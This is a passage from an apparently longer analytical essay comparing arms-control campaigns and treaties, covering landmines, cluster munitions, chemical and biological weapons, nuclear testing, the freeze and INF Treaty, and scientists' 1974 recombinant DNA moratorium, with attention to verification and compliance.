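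Casualties are also a poor measure of compliance. Myanmar and Syria, neither of which has joined the treaty, accounted for about half of the 2025 total. Many of Syria's victims were civilians returning home to old minefields after the Assad government fell. Landmine Monitor (2025) reports that improvised mines caused more casualties in 2024 than any other type, and these are often the work of armed groups that cannot sign treaties.

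Use and production are better measures. Most of the governments that the 2025 edition named as users were non-members (Russia, Myanmar, Iran and North Korea). Thailand accused its fellow member Cambodia of laying mines on their border, which Cambodia denied, and there were growing signs that Ukraine had used mines. In 1996 Jaksic counted 56 countries that made landmines of any kind. The 2025 list of states that make anti-personnel mines, or have not renounced making them, had twelve states, all outside the treaty, and only four appeared to be actively producing or developing the mines. The two counts cover different things, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large a fall. For about 25 years, then, compliance among members was high, and the treaty had some influence on other states.

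### The withdrawals

Russia's war in Ukraine led governments near Russia to value landmines more, although neither the treaty's text nor the injuries that mines cause had changed. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in mid-2025 that they would leave the treaty, citing the security situation in their region. No state had ever left before. The Baltic withdrawals took effect in December, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February. The Marshall Islands, Tonga and Lebanon have joined, partly offsetting the losses, and the treaty now has 162 members.

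The departing states want large numbers of mines. Teknisk Ukeblad reports that Norwegian People's Aid, a mine-clearing charity, estimates Poland will buy nearly 15 million from domestic producers. Finland has announced plans to make a million from 2028. Poland and Finland were also the last European Union members to join the ban, both in 2012. It seems likely that their armed forces never fully accepted the case against mines, and that their governments overruled them only while the threat from Russia seemed remote.

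Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a member that is at war when its six months' notice expires remains bound until the war ends. In July 2025 Ukraine therefore told the UN that it was suspending the treaty, which the treaty does not allow. Military analysts quoted in The Star's *Landmine casualties hit a four-year high* (2025) thought that freedom from the treaty could help Ukraine slow Russian advances. Ukraine was already in breach, because it had missed its 2010 deadline for destroying its stockpile. UN News (2025) described signs that Ukrainian forces had laid mines in 2024 and 2025, some apparently from drones, and the 2026 Monitor found that Ukraine had used them. The exit clause was meant to hold members to the ban in wartime, when they would most want to escape it, but it also gave Ukraine's neighbours a reason to leave while they were still at peace.

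The United States, which had still not joined the treaty as of November 2026, moved in the same direction. In 2022 President Biden limited American use of anti-personnel mines to the Korean peninsula, but in November and December 2024 his administration announced two transfers of mines to Ukraine, apparently reversing a 1992 moratorium on exports. Officials said these mines would become inert within weeks at most. The treaty makes no exception for such mines, and the ICRC had doubted in a 1996 study that they would greatly reduce civilian casualties. Survivors protested at the treaty's review conference in Cambodia that November (Human Rights Watch, *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban*, 2025).

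Officials and campaigners disagree about whether mines have become more useful. Ukraine's foreign ministry says Russia's mass use of them has created "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor". Raymond Johansen, who leads Norwegian People's Aid, says they have very limited value in modern warfare and that almost all the people they hurt are civilians. Both could be partly right. Blagden found some tactical value where defenders watch a minefield and cover it with fire. The long, static front in Ukraine, with drones constantly overhead, meets that condition better than most of the 26 conflicts in the study.

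A greater threat does not always lead a state to leave the treaty. Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in, and Lebanon joined during an armed conflict. Norway hosted the negotiations in 1997 and has spent heavily on mine clearance since, so leaving would do its government more political damage than it did Poland's. Perceived military value explains much of the pattern, but the political damage from breaking with the rule matters too.

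### Do states ban only what they do not need?

Sceptics of arms control can point to the withdrawals as proof of an old argument, which runs roughly as follows:

- Armed forces know which weapons they need.
- States accept bans only on weapons they do not need, and abandon a ban when that changes.
- They would have given up useless weapons anyway.
- Therefore treaties add nothing.

The history of landmines gives little reason to trust armed forces' judgement about which weapons they need. In 1994 experts called mines irreplaceable, although no army seems to have tested whether they were. When an institution has never tested its belief that it needs a weapon, a campaign can change that belief by testing it. A ban that follows may well cover only weapons that states no longer think they need, but the campaign will have helped change their minds.

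The claim that states accept bans only on weapons they do not need fits the landmine treaty well, at least for the largest military powers and the five states that left. But the claim becomes circular if the only evidence that Norway does not need mines is that Norway gave them up, because then no case could count against it. A fair test needs evidence of mines' usefulness that does not depend on whether the state signed.

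The weakest premise is that useless weapons would disappear by themselves. A mine that costs $3 does not have to be very useful for an army to keep it, and nearly every army kept mines before the treaty. Finland destroyed about a million mines to comply, and now that it wants them back, it has to wait until 2028 for production to begin. Joining may have been unwise, but the treaty has still left Finland without the weapon for years.

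### Cluster munitions, gas and germs

Cluster munitions are bombs, shells or rockets that scatter many small explosives over a wide area. Some fail to explode and then act much like mines. A 2008 treaty bans cluster munitions, and MAG describes it as inspired by the landmine ban. Like that ban, it was negotiated outside the consensus forum. More than 100 states have joined, but not the United States, Russia, China or Ukraine. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions in their current war, and the United States began sending them to Ukraine in 2023. Lithuania left the treaty in March 2025. Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people that year, an increase of nearly 240 per cent, according to MAG's *New reports deadly legacy of cluster munitions* (2026).

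Most of this evidence supports the sceptic, but Britain is an exception. British forces fired cluster shells around Basra in 2003, so they saw a use for them. Five years later Britain signed the treaty banning them, and then destroyed its whole stockpile. British generals could use other artillery and guided bombs instead, so they gave up something useful but replaceable. Many weapons are like this, but the sceptic assumes that every weapon is either needed or useless.

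Chemical weapons are a harder case for the sceptic. Scholars disagree about how effective they are, but gas clearly works against people without masks. Iraq used it against Iranian infantry in the 1980s, and Syrian government forces used it against rebel-held towns. Yet nearly every state has joined the 1993 convention banning them. Members declared more than 70,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and the United States destroyed the last of that declared stock in July 2023.

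By most accounts South Korea had destroyed its chemical weapons by 2008, yet it refuses to give up landmines. A sceptic could argue that Washington and Moscow gave up gas because they had nuclear weapons and no longer needed it. But South Korea has no nuclear weapons of its own, and North Korea never joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and probably has a large chemical arsenal. South Korea does rely on American protection, and it may find mines more useful than gas on a fortified border. But the stigma attached to gas is also much older and stronger than the stigma attached to mines, which probably made it easier to give up a weapon that still had some use.

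The stigma against chemical weapons has not stopped every government from using them. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus nearly led to an American air strike, but international investigators later found that its air force had kept using chemical weapons. Gas was useful enough to outweigh the disgrace because the government was fighting for survival against people who had no gas masks.

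The history of biological weapons at first seems to support the sceptic. In November 1969 President Nixon renounced them for the United States, though no treaty required it. His advisers thought germs were slow and unpredictable on a battlefield, and the country already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. They also worried that American research would show poorer states how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The United States therefore gave up little and had something to gain if others followed. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention turned this policy into a general ban on developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons.

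The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. From the early 1970s, a network of supposedly civilian institutes worked alongside military laboratories on anthrax, plague and smallpox. At its height, the programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government did not admit the military source until 1992, under President Yeltsin.

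The sceptic's rule is therefore better at predicting whether a state will comply with a treaty than whether it will sign one. The Soviet government formally renounced a weapon that it valued highly, but it kept its weapons programme while the Americans ended theirs. It could do so because the convention provided for no inspections, and violations were hard to spot because a laboratory that breeds anthrax for a bomb looks much like one that breeds it for a vaccine.

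## Verifiability: the nuclear test ban and the nuclear freeze

A nuclear explosion is much harder to hide than a batch of anthrax. A test in the open air throws up radioactive dust that foreign aircraft can collect thousands of miles away. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop the tests they could detect from a distance, but they kept testing underground because they could not agree on how to verify a ban on underground tests. Twenty years later American campaigners demanded a freeze on the whole nuclear arms race, and their opponents said that nobody could verify it.

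Both cases fit the idea that a demand is more likely to succeed when breaches are easy to detect. But governments also cited verification when they had other reasons for refusing, so their objections are not always reliable evidence of what they could detect.

### Detection, access and trust

Verifiability depends on three things that can change independently: whether instruments outside a country can detect a breach (technical detectability), whether inspectors may enter the country to check (agreed access), and whether governments and their domestic critics believe the result (political trust). A seismometer can record a tremor, but inspectors may have to drill at the site to learn whether a bomb caused it. A senator who is sure that the other side cheats may still object that inspectors did not drill everywhere.

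People can lose trust in test monitoring even when the instruments work. In September 1957 the United States carried out Rainier, its first fully contained underground test, in Nevada. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the tests and opposed a ban, announced the following March that no station more than 250 miles away had detected the blast. The journalist I. F. Stone found that a government station in Alaska had detected it from 2,300 miles away, and the commission corrected its figure.

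Inspectors who confirm that a country has only a few missiles also learn where those missiles are and how to destroy them. An arms control agreement needs enough openness to expose cheating, but that openness may leave the inspected country too vulnerable to accept the agreement. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this trade-off prevents many agreements.

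The Soviet Union had good reason to worry about this around 1960. Its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted about his missiles, but only a handful could reach America, and they stood on exposed launch pads. Secrecy hid this weakness. When President Eisenhower proposed in July 1955 that the two countries let each other photograph their territory from the air, Moscow took two weeks to refuse, according to *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study by the American defence research organisation CNA.

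Negotiators can sometimes design inspections that don't reveal weapon secrets. Under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid their shape. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that negotiators considered state secrets, commercial secrets and cost, as well as catching cheats, when they wrote inspection rules.

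### Fallout and the 1963 treaty

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a 15-megaton hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. One of the boat's 23 crew members died that September. Nuclear tests now had identifiable victims. Scientists soon found strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions, in milk and children's teeth.

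Until the late 1950s, campaigners mostly asked governments to ban the bomb itself. Then a halt to testing became the shared demand of groups such as the Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), founded in 1957, and later Women Strike for Peace. The historian Wittner argues in *Disarmament movement lessons from yesteryear* (2009) that a single recognisable aim let many organisations pool their strength.

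The Soviet Union announced in March 1958 that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did too. After seven months of hurried last tests, all three stopped. The moratorium lasted nearly three years without inspectors. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and exploded a 50-megaton bomb that October, the largest ever. CNA lists doubts about verification among the pressures on the moratorium, but the Soviet tests that ended it could be detected without inspectors.

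Underground tests were the hardest part of a test ban to verify. In the summer of 1958, Western and Soviet-bloc experts met in Geneva and agreed that a worldwide network of 160 to 170 land stations could probably identify most explosions down to five kilotons, about a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Within months, new American measurements from Nevada implied that small tests would be harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought. Then the physicist Albert Latter calculated that a bomb set off inside a huge underground cavity would shake the ground far less than one packed in rock, an effect called decoupling. The United States tested this in a Mississippi salt dome in 1966, and the seismic signal shrank about seventyfold.

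Weaker instruments made a ban more dependent on on-site inspections, and negotiators spent years arguing over how many to allow. According to a chronology in Time, the Soviet Union offered three a year in August 1960, while the United States suggested 20. In November 1961 the Soviet Union withdrew its offer, saying the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". By February 1963 the United States had come down to seven, and the Soviet Union again spoke of two or three. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, part of the official record of American diplomacy, notes that Kennedy's officials disagreed about how many they needed.

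A rough calculation shows the difference between seven inspections and three. Suppose that monitoring stations recorded 70 ambiguous tremors in the Soviet Union in a year, and that five of them were secret tests. If inspectors picked seven tremors at random, they would have about a 42 per cent chance of visiting at least one test site. With three inspections, the chance would fall to about 20 per cent. Real inspectors would choose the most suspicious tremors, which would improve their odds, but they would still have to find traces of an explosion hundreds of metres underground. Neither seven nor three inspections could guarantee discovery, so the choice depended on how much risk of discovery would deter cheating and how many foreign inspections a secretive government would tolerate.

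A misunderstanding made the disagreement over inspections worse. Khrushchev believed that American officials had told his diplomats three inspections would be enough, and he had persuaded his colleagues on that basis. In April 1963 he complained to Norman Cousins, a magazine editor and co-founder of SANE who was carrying messages between him and President Kennedy. Kennedy needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate and doubted that it would accept fewer inspections than the United States was asking for.

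In July 1963 negotiators in Moscow left underground tests out of the treaty and agreed on the rest in under two weeks. The treaty bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It provides for no inspections, because each side could already watch for such tests with its own aircraft, ships and sensors. The US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

Wittner credits the treaty "in large part" to the protests. Others give more weight to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev, and to Kennedy's fear that many more countries would soon have the bomb. The treaty stopped the tests that had alarmed the public but did little to restrict the weapons programmes, which suggests that protest mattered.

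Verification also only partly explains why the treaty still allowed underground tests. American weapons laboratories and military chiefs wanted to keep testing, and Kennedy promised them an active underground programme to win their support. Underground tests were both harder to detect and more valuable to keep, so the outcome alone can't show which mattered more. They were also a close substitute for the tests the treaty banned, which made the ban easy to accept.

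The treaty's three original parties have kept its main provision and have not tested in the atmosphere since signing. France, which refused to sign, did so until 1974, and China until 1980. The treaty also forbids underground tests whose debris drifts beyond the country's borders, and both superpowers broke that rule. The National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) describes how American officials identified Soviet "technical violations" of this kind. The two governments could detect each other's breaches but did not want to lose the treaty over them, and a "gentlemen's agreement" spared both public criticism.

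The treaty was disappointing as a step towards disarmament. Meyer points out in *How to Save the World*, a sociologist's study of anti-nuclear movements, that the number of tests increased after 1963. Roughly three-quarters of nuclear explosions in history took place underground. Once the fallout was gone, the movement lost its most persuasive complaint, and the tests that continued were out of sight for most people.

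### From underground tests to a comprehensive ban

Seismologists got steadily better at telling bombs from earthquakes, but governments' willingness to stop testing did not grow as much. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990. *The return of nuclear testing?*, a collection of articles by specialists from Arms Control Wonk, reports that arguments over Soviet cheating were holding it up in the Reagan years.

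In 1982 President Reagan declined to resume talks on a complete test ban, citing concerns about verification. Science for Peace, a Canadian peace group, recorded at the time that the geophysicists Lynn Sykes and Jack Evernden disagreed and thought seismometers could verify a ban without on-site inspections. The administration later said that the United States would need to test for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons. Better seismology could not have resolved that objection, which suggests that verification was at most part of the reason for declining.

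Campaigners secured some access themselves. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place American scientists and seismometers near the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan. Soviet officials had treated such visits as espionage for 30 years. In 1988 each government let the other measure an explosion at its test site, and the 1974 treaty entered into force in 1990.

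Protest also reached the Soviet test site. Harrison recounts how a movement led by the Kazakh poet Olzhas Suleimenov forced the authorities to cancel 11 of the 18 tests planned there in 1989, and the site closed two years later. The Soviet Union held its last test in 1990 and the United States in 1992, when Congress imposed a moratorium. France and China finished their final test series in 1996.

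By then governments were negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which forbids every nuclear explosion, however small. Their forum in Geneva required consensus, and the talks ended without it in August 1996, chiefly because India objected. *30 years later* (2026), an article from IPPNW, an international federation of doctors against nuclear war, describes how supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by vote on 10 September. Landmine campaigners avoided a veto in much the same way a year later. But the CTBT enters into force only when 44 named states with nuclear technology have ratified it, so any one of them can still block it by not ratifying.

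Eight of the 44 have not ratified the treaty, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Opponents argued that very small tests could escape detection and that the country might one day need to test again.

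Compliance has nevertheless been far better than adoption. The treaty has 188 signatories, none of which is openly violating it, according to *The CTBT at 30* (2026), a speech by the head of the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that favours the treaty. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea are known to have tested since 1996, and none of them had signed. The last confirmed explosion was North Korea's in September 2017. The treaty's monitoring network, which works better than its designers expected, has about 300 stations that detect vibrations in the ground, sea and air and sample the air for radioactive particles.

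This restraint comes partly from fear of discovery and partly from a reduced need to test. The United States had data from more than a thousand tests and now relies on computer models and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. China tested only about 45 times, so it may have more to learn from another series of tests.

The remaining dispute is about small explosions. In early 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a secret test at Lop Nur, its old test site, in June 2020. American officials think China weakened the signal by decoupling, the method Latter worked out in 1959. China called the charge "entirely unfounded", according to Reuters' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026). The Arms Control Association says the available seismic data are inconclusive. An inspection team might have settled the matter, but the treaty allows inspections only once it is in force.

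So the doubts that helped keep the Senate from ratifying the treaty are hard to resolve because states such as the United States have not ratified it. Governments have tried to resolve them in other ways. On 30 September 2026, the American nuclear weapons agency set off conventional explosives in a Nevada tunnel to learn how to recognise a decoupled blast. A week later, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the United States was pressing China for mutual visits to nuclear sites.

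A suspected breach can endanger a rule almost as much as a proven one. If a government resumes nuclear testing because it suspects a rival, the moratorium could collapse even if the rival never cheated. In the autumn of 2025, President Trump ordered tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), two arms control specialists, could not establish in their podcast *A Return to Nuclear Testing* whether he meant explosions or only missile launches. Lederer (2026) reported in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* that Russia had also threatened to resume testing.

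### The freeze campaign

The nuclear freeze was a broader demand by design. Randall Forsberg, an American defence analyst who had worked at SIPRI in Stockholm, noticed in 1979 that many peace groups wanted the United States to unilaterally stop making nuclear weapons. According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, she told them that most Americans would agree if they asked both superpowers to stop together.

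In her four-page *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*, published in April 1980, Forsberg asked the United States and the Soviet Union to adopt "a mutual freeze on the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons". The freeze would also cover missiles and new aircraft designed mainly to carry nuclear weapons. She presented it as a verifiable first step, with reductions to follow. In Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable*, she said the proposal had to be "simple, effective and bilateral in order to involve people".

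That November, voters in three Massachusetts state senate districts approved the idea, while the country elected Ronald Reagan, who had opposed the most recent arms treaty with Moscow. His officials talked of "prevailing" in a nuclear war and planned large increases in military spending. Meyer argues that anti-nuclear movements grow at such moments, when experts who have lost the argument inside government appeal to the public.

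The freeze had more measurable public backing than any other demand in this comparison. On 12 June 1982 perhaps a million people marched to Central Park in New York, in what was then the largest political demonstration in American history. That autumn the freeze won in nine of the ten states where it was on the ballot, by Wittner's count, and polls put support as high as 80 per cent.

Congress was more cautious. In August 1982 the House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by 204 votes to 202, in favour of a substitute that Reagan preferred. In May 1983, after Democrats gained seats in the midterm elections, the House passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149. It only asked the president to negotiate, and opponents had added an amendment that would end the freeze if reductions did not follow within a set time. Three weeks later the House voted to fund the MX, a new ten-warhead missile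 that a freeze would have stopped. The Senate set the freeze aside in October by 58 votes to 40.

Walter Mondale, the Democratic candidate for president in 1984, supported the freeze, and Reagan beat him in 49 of the 50 states. Voters had many other reasons to re-elect Reagan, including a strong economy. Still, millions of people who had told pollsters they wanted a freeze evidently did not want it enough to vote against a president who refused it.

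### The quarrel over checking a freeze

Parts of a freeze would have been easy to check with the methods of the time. Satellites could count missile silos and bombers and watch submarines under construction. Radar and radio receivers could follow missile test flights, and seismometers could detect all but the smallest nuclear tests. Production would have been much harder to check. A satellite can photograph the roof of a warhead factory but not what the workers inside are assembling, and cruise missiles are small enough to leave the factory in an ordinary lorry.

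Forsberg thought a complete halt would be easier to verify than a partial one. If a treaty allows 1,000 missiles, somebody has to count them, but if it bans production, a single new missile proves a breach. In her 1982 *Scientific American* article, *Bilateral nuclear-weapon freeze*, she accepted that verification would still need observation on the ground as well as from space. She would also have let some plants stay open under special safeguards to maintain aging weapons, and each of these plants would have been a place to hide extra production.

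Experts sympathetic to the freeze expected it to have more exceptions. The Federation of American Scientists (1982) published a chart of what intelligence systems could check and proposed that negotiators aim to stop the main parts of the arms race. Negotiators would exempt an activity only if they saw no way to halt it or if including it would hopelessly complicate the agreement. A freeze negotiated on those terms might well have left out warhead production, much as the 1963 treaty left out underground tests.

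Opponents also argued that a freeze would be unfair even if both sides obeyed it. Reagan said it would legitimise a great Soviet advantage, and the conservative Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* called it "a false answer". The Soviet Union had more large land-based missiles, and some American planners feared these could destroy America's own missiles in a surprise attack. It had also deployed more than 300 SS-20s, mobile missiles with three warheads each, many of which could reach any capital in western Europe. NATO had no equivalent on land and planned to install American missiles from late 1983. A freeze before then would have left the SS-20s in place and kept the American missiles out.

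Supporters replied that the two arsenals were roughly equal overall. The United States had more long-range warheads in total, and most of them were on submarines and bombers, which a surprise attack could not easily destroy. A freeze would also have stopped the next generation of Soviet missiles. Supporters argued that the new, more accurate weapons on both sides made a first strike tempting, so stopping now was safer than trying to catch up.

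The advantage argument was strongest for Europe and weak for the world as a whole, since either side could have destroyed the other many times over. The verification argument has held up better. The Soviet government had never accepted routine inspection of its weapons plants, and it was secretly breaking the convention on biological weapons. In 1983 American satellites also spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty forbade it. Moscow denied the breach for six years before admitting it. Detecting the violation did not persuade Moscow to stop quickly, and it hardened the view in Washington that the Soviets could not be trusted.

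### Protest, Gorbachev and the 1987 missile treaty

Reagan rejected the freeze but changed his rhetoric. On 17 April 1982, as the movement grew quickly, he said in a radio address that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and told those protesting against nuclear war that he was with them. Talks on long-range weapons opened in Geneva that June but achieved little. The Soviet delegation walked out of the parallel talks on missiles in Europe in November 1983, when the first American missiles arrived there. Reagan gave a conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union in January 1984, and negotiations resumed in 1985.

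The result was the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed on 8 December 1987. It abolished all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them, including every SS-20. If the freeze movement helped bring this about, it was a large indirect success. Governments refused a freeze but later gave up weapons that a freeze would have let the Soviet Union keep.

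Of the scholars who credit the movement, Wittner gives it the most credit. In his account, protest strengthened the resolve of Democrats in Congress and turned a president who had opposed every earlier nuclear arms treaty into a champion of abolition. Wittner is sympathetic to the movement and urges readers to join its successors, and his short account gives little weight to other causes.

Meyer makes a more limited claim. He calls the change in Reagan's rhetoric "small but not insignificant" and thinks protest pushed the administration back into arms control, which later gave Gorbachev leverage for reform at home. He adds that Congress paid for fewer new weapons than planners had wanted. The Air Force deployed 50 MX missiles, for example, although the Carter administration had planned 200. Meyer also warns that officials rarely admit giving way, so their memoirs are poor evidence in either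 direction.

In *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998), the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf argued that protest can move a government towards negotiation through elections, through alliances with members of Congress, and by strengthening officials who already favour talks. During the freeze campaign, moderates in Congress made their votes for the MX missile conditional on a more flexible American position at the Geneva arms talks. Knopf's argument concerns the American decision to seek an agreement, but a treaty also required Soviet agreement.

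Those who credit Gorbachev start from that point. In November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the planned American missiles if Moscow scrapped all its SS-20s, but Soviet leaders rejected this "zero option" as one-sided. Gorbachev, who took power in March 1985, accepted nearly the same terms. In February 1987 he dropped his demand that the deal also limit Reagan's missile defence programme, and he agreed to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the Americans. He wanted to cut the cost of the arms race and revive the Soviet economy. The American freeze campaign had faded by then.

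Defenders of Reagan's build-up say that Gorbachev made concessions because he had to. The new American missiles in West Germany could hit targets in the western Soviet Union within minutes, and the only way to get rid of them was to trade the SS-20s. This account counts against the movement, since a freeze adopted in 1982 would have kept those missiles out of Europe and left NATO with less to trade. But the account does not explain the timing. When the missiles began to arrive in 1983, the Soviets walked out of the talks, and they made concessions only after Gorbachev came to power.

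Reagan's change of tone needs a different explanation, because it came before Gorbachev took power. In *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), the political scientist Beth Fischer traced it to the autumn of 1983, when Reagan saw a briefing on American war plans and learned that a NATO exercise had alarmed Moscow. He had also watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it left him greatly depressed. Meyer counts the film among the movement's cultural products, so the movement may have been partly responsible for its effect on Reagan, though no organiser planned it. Reagan was also about to run for re-election, which may have influenced his tone.

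The evidence for the movement's influence is good for 1982 but weak for 1987. In 1982, Reagan addressed the protesters directly, and members of Congress bargained openly over the MX. The zero option is harder to credit to the freeze campaign, because Reagan proposed it before the campaign became a national force in America. But hundreds of thousands of Europeans had already marched against the planned missiles, and his offer was partly a response to them. Western protest probably helped prompt an ambitious proposal, which remained open until a Soviet leader was willing to accept it.

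The INF Treaty also settled part of the argument about verification. As Forsberg had argued, abolishing a whole class of missiles made cheating easier to prove, because any such missile found after the deadline was a breach. The treaty did not control warheads, which both sides could remove and keep before destroying the missiles. Its inspectors visited bases and kept a permanent watch at the gates of one missile plant in each country. Little about these methods was new in 1987, and the Soviet Union accepted them because its government had changed.

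The United States, though an open society, faced the same trade-off that had troubled Khrushchev. It had long demanded inspections "anywhere, anytime", but once Moscow looked ready to agree, American officials realised that Soviet inspectors could ask to visit American intelligence sites and private contractors, and they scaled the proposal back.

Baker finds no known major failure in verifying the INF Treaty or the later treaties on long-range weapons, though undetected breaches would not be on record. Baker also notes that the superpowers tried inspections on intermediate-range missiles before extending them to the long-range weapons they valued more. The freeze would have required inspecting both kinds of weapons at once.

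INF inspections ended in 2001, long after the missiles were gone. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a new cruise missile that the treaty banned. Russia denied it, and the United States withdrew in 2019. American intelligence had evidently detected the missile without inspectors, but the two governments no longer had enough trust or common interest to repair the treaty.

### What remains after New START

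New START took effect in February 2011. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, with up to 18 inspections a year. The inspections paused during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how Russia formally halted them in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both countries said they would keep to the numerical limits, but neither could fully check the other. They can count silos and bombers by satellite, but without inspectors it is hard to know how many warheads each missile carries.

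New START expired on 5 February 2026. President Putin had offered to keep observing its central limits while the two sides negotiated, but President Trump turned the offer down, according to *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (Arms Control Association, 2026). *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. That period passed without a successor treaty. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman complained that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

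No treaty now limits how many nuclear weapons the United States and Russia may deploy. The 1963 treaty still binds both, and neither is known to have broken the moratorium on underground explosions. On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and President Xi of China met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They also reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, as Reagan had said on the radio in 1982.

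The Arms Control Association responded by asking for a freeze. It wants the three countries, along with Britain and France, to stop increasing their nuclear forces, especially long-range missiles and bombers, and to add no warheads to existing missiles. Satellites could check much of the first part, but checking the pledge on warheads would again require inspectors.

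## Who has to comply: the recombinant DNA moratorium and other halts by scientists

The nuclear freeze needed the consent of only two governments but never got it. In July 1974, eleven American biologists asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain gene-splicing experiments, and as far as anyone knows, all of them did. Success therefore doesn't depend only on how few parties have to comply.

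Compliance also depends on who the parties are and what holds them to a rule. Scientists depend on grants, journals and their reputation among colleagues, and they have to obey the law. A funding agency can stop an experiment in every laboratory it funds, so a demand on hundreds of researchers may need the agreement of only one office. No outside body had comparable power over the American or Soviet government.

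### The letter of July 1974

Researchers make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from one organism and joining it to DNA from another. When they put it into bacteria, the bacteria copy the new genes as they multiply and may make the proteins those genes encode.

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, postponed part of a recombinant DNA experiment before anybody organised a campaign. In 1971 he planned to combine bacterial genes with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. The hybrid might then have gone into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, heard about the plan and telephoned Berg to object. Berg consulted other colleagues and put off the *E. coli* part of the work. Donald Fredrickson, who later ran the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, describes these events in his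 essay *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991).

By 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, at two Californian universities, had spliced antibiotic-resistance genes together and inserted them into *E. coli*. When Boyer described the method at a conference that June, participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. The Academy asked Berg to take this on, and he gathered a small group in April 1974.

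The resulting letter appeared in *Science* on 26 July. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment:

- making new plasmids (small rings of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria) that might give a strain antibiotic resistance or toxins it did not already have, or that combined resistances to useful antibiotics in ways not found in nature;
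- joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

They asked researchers only to think carefully before joining other animal DNA to bacterial DNA, so work on toad and fruit fly genes could continue. They admitted that their concern was based on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the halt might prevent some worthwhile research. The halt would last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to contain them. They also called for an NIH advisory committee and an international meeting early in 1975.

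The moratorium was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Nobody inspected laboratories, so this judgement rests on the absence of any reported breach. But the field was small and competitive, and anyone who had done the experiments would have wanted to publish them. Some researchers gave up work in progress. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama, for example, pledged to stop his plasmid experiments and sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum on the dangers.

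### Asilomar and the containment rules

About 150 scientists, some 90 of them American, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, from 24 to 27 February 1975. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA and signed the July letter, called for an end to the moratorium. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked what had changed in six months. On the third evening a panel of lawyers explained who might be liable if somebody fell ill, and one suggested that the Secretary of Labor could gain authority over the research. By Fredrickson's account, this made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves.

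The organisers wrote a statement overnight, and the participants approved it around noon on the last day, with four or five voting against. Two of them were Watson and Cohen, who had both signed the letter that started the halt.

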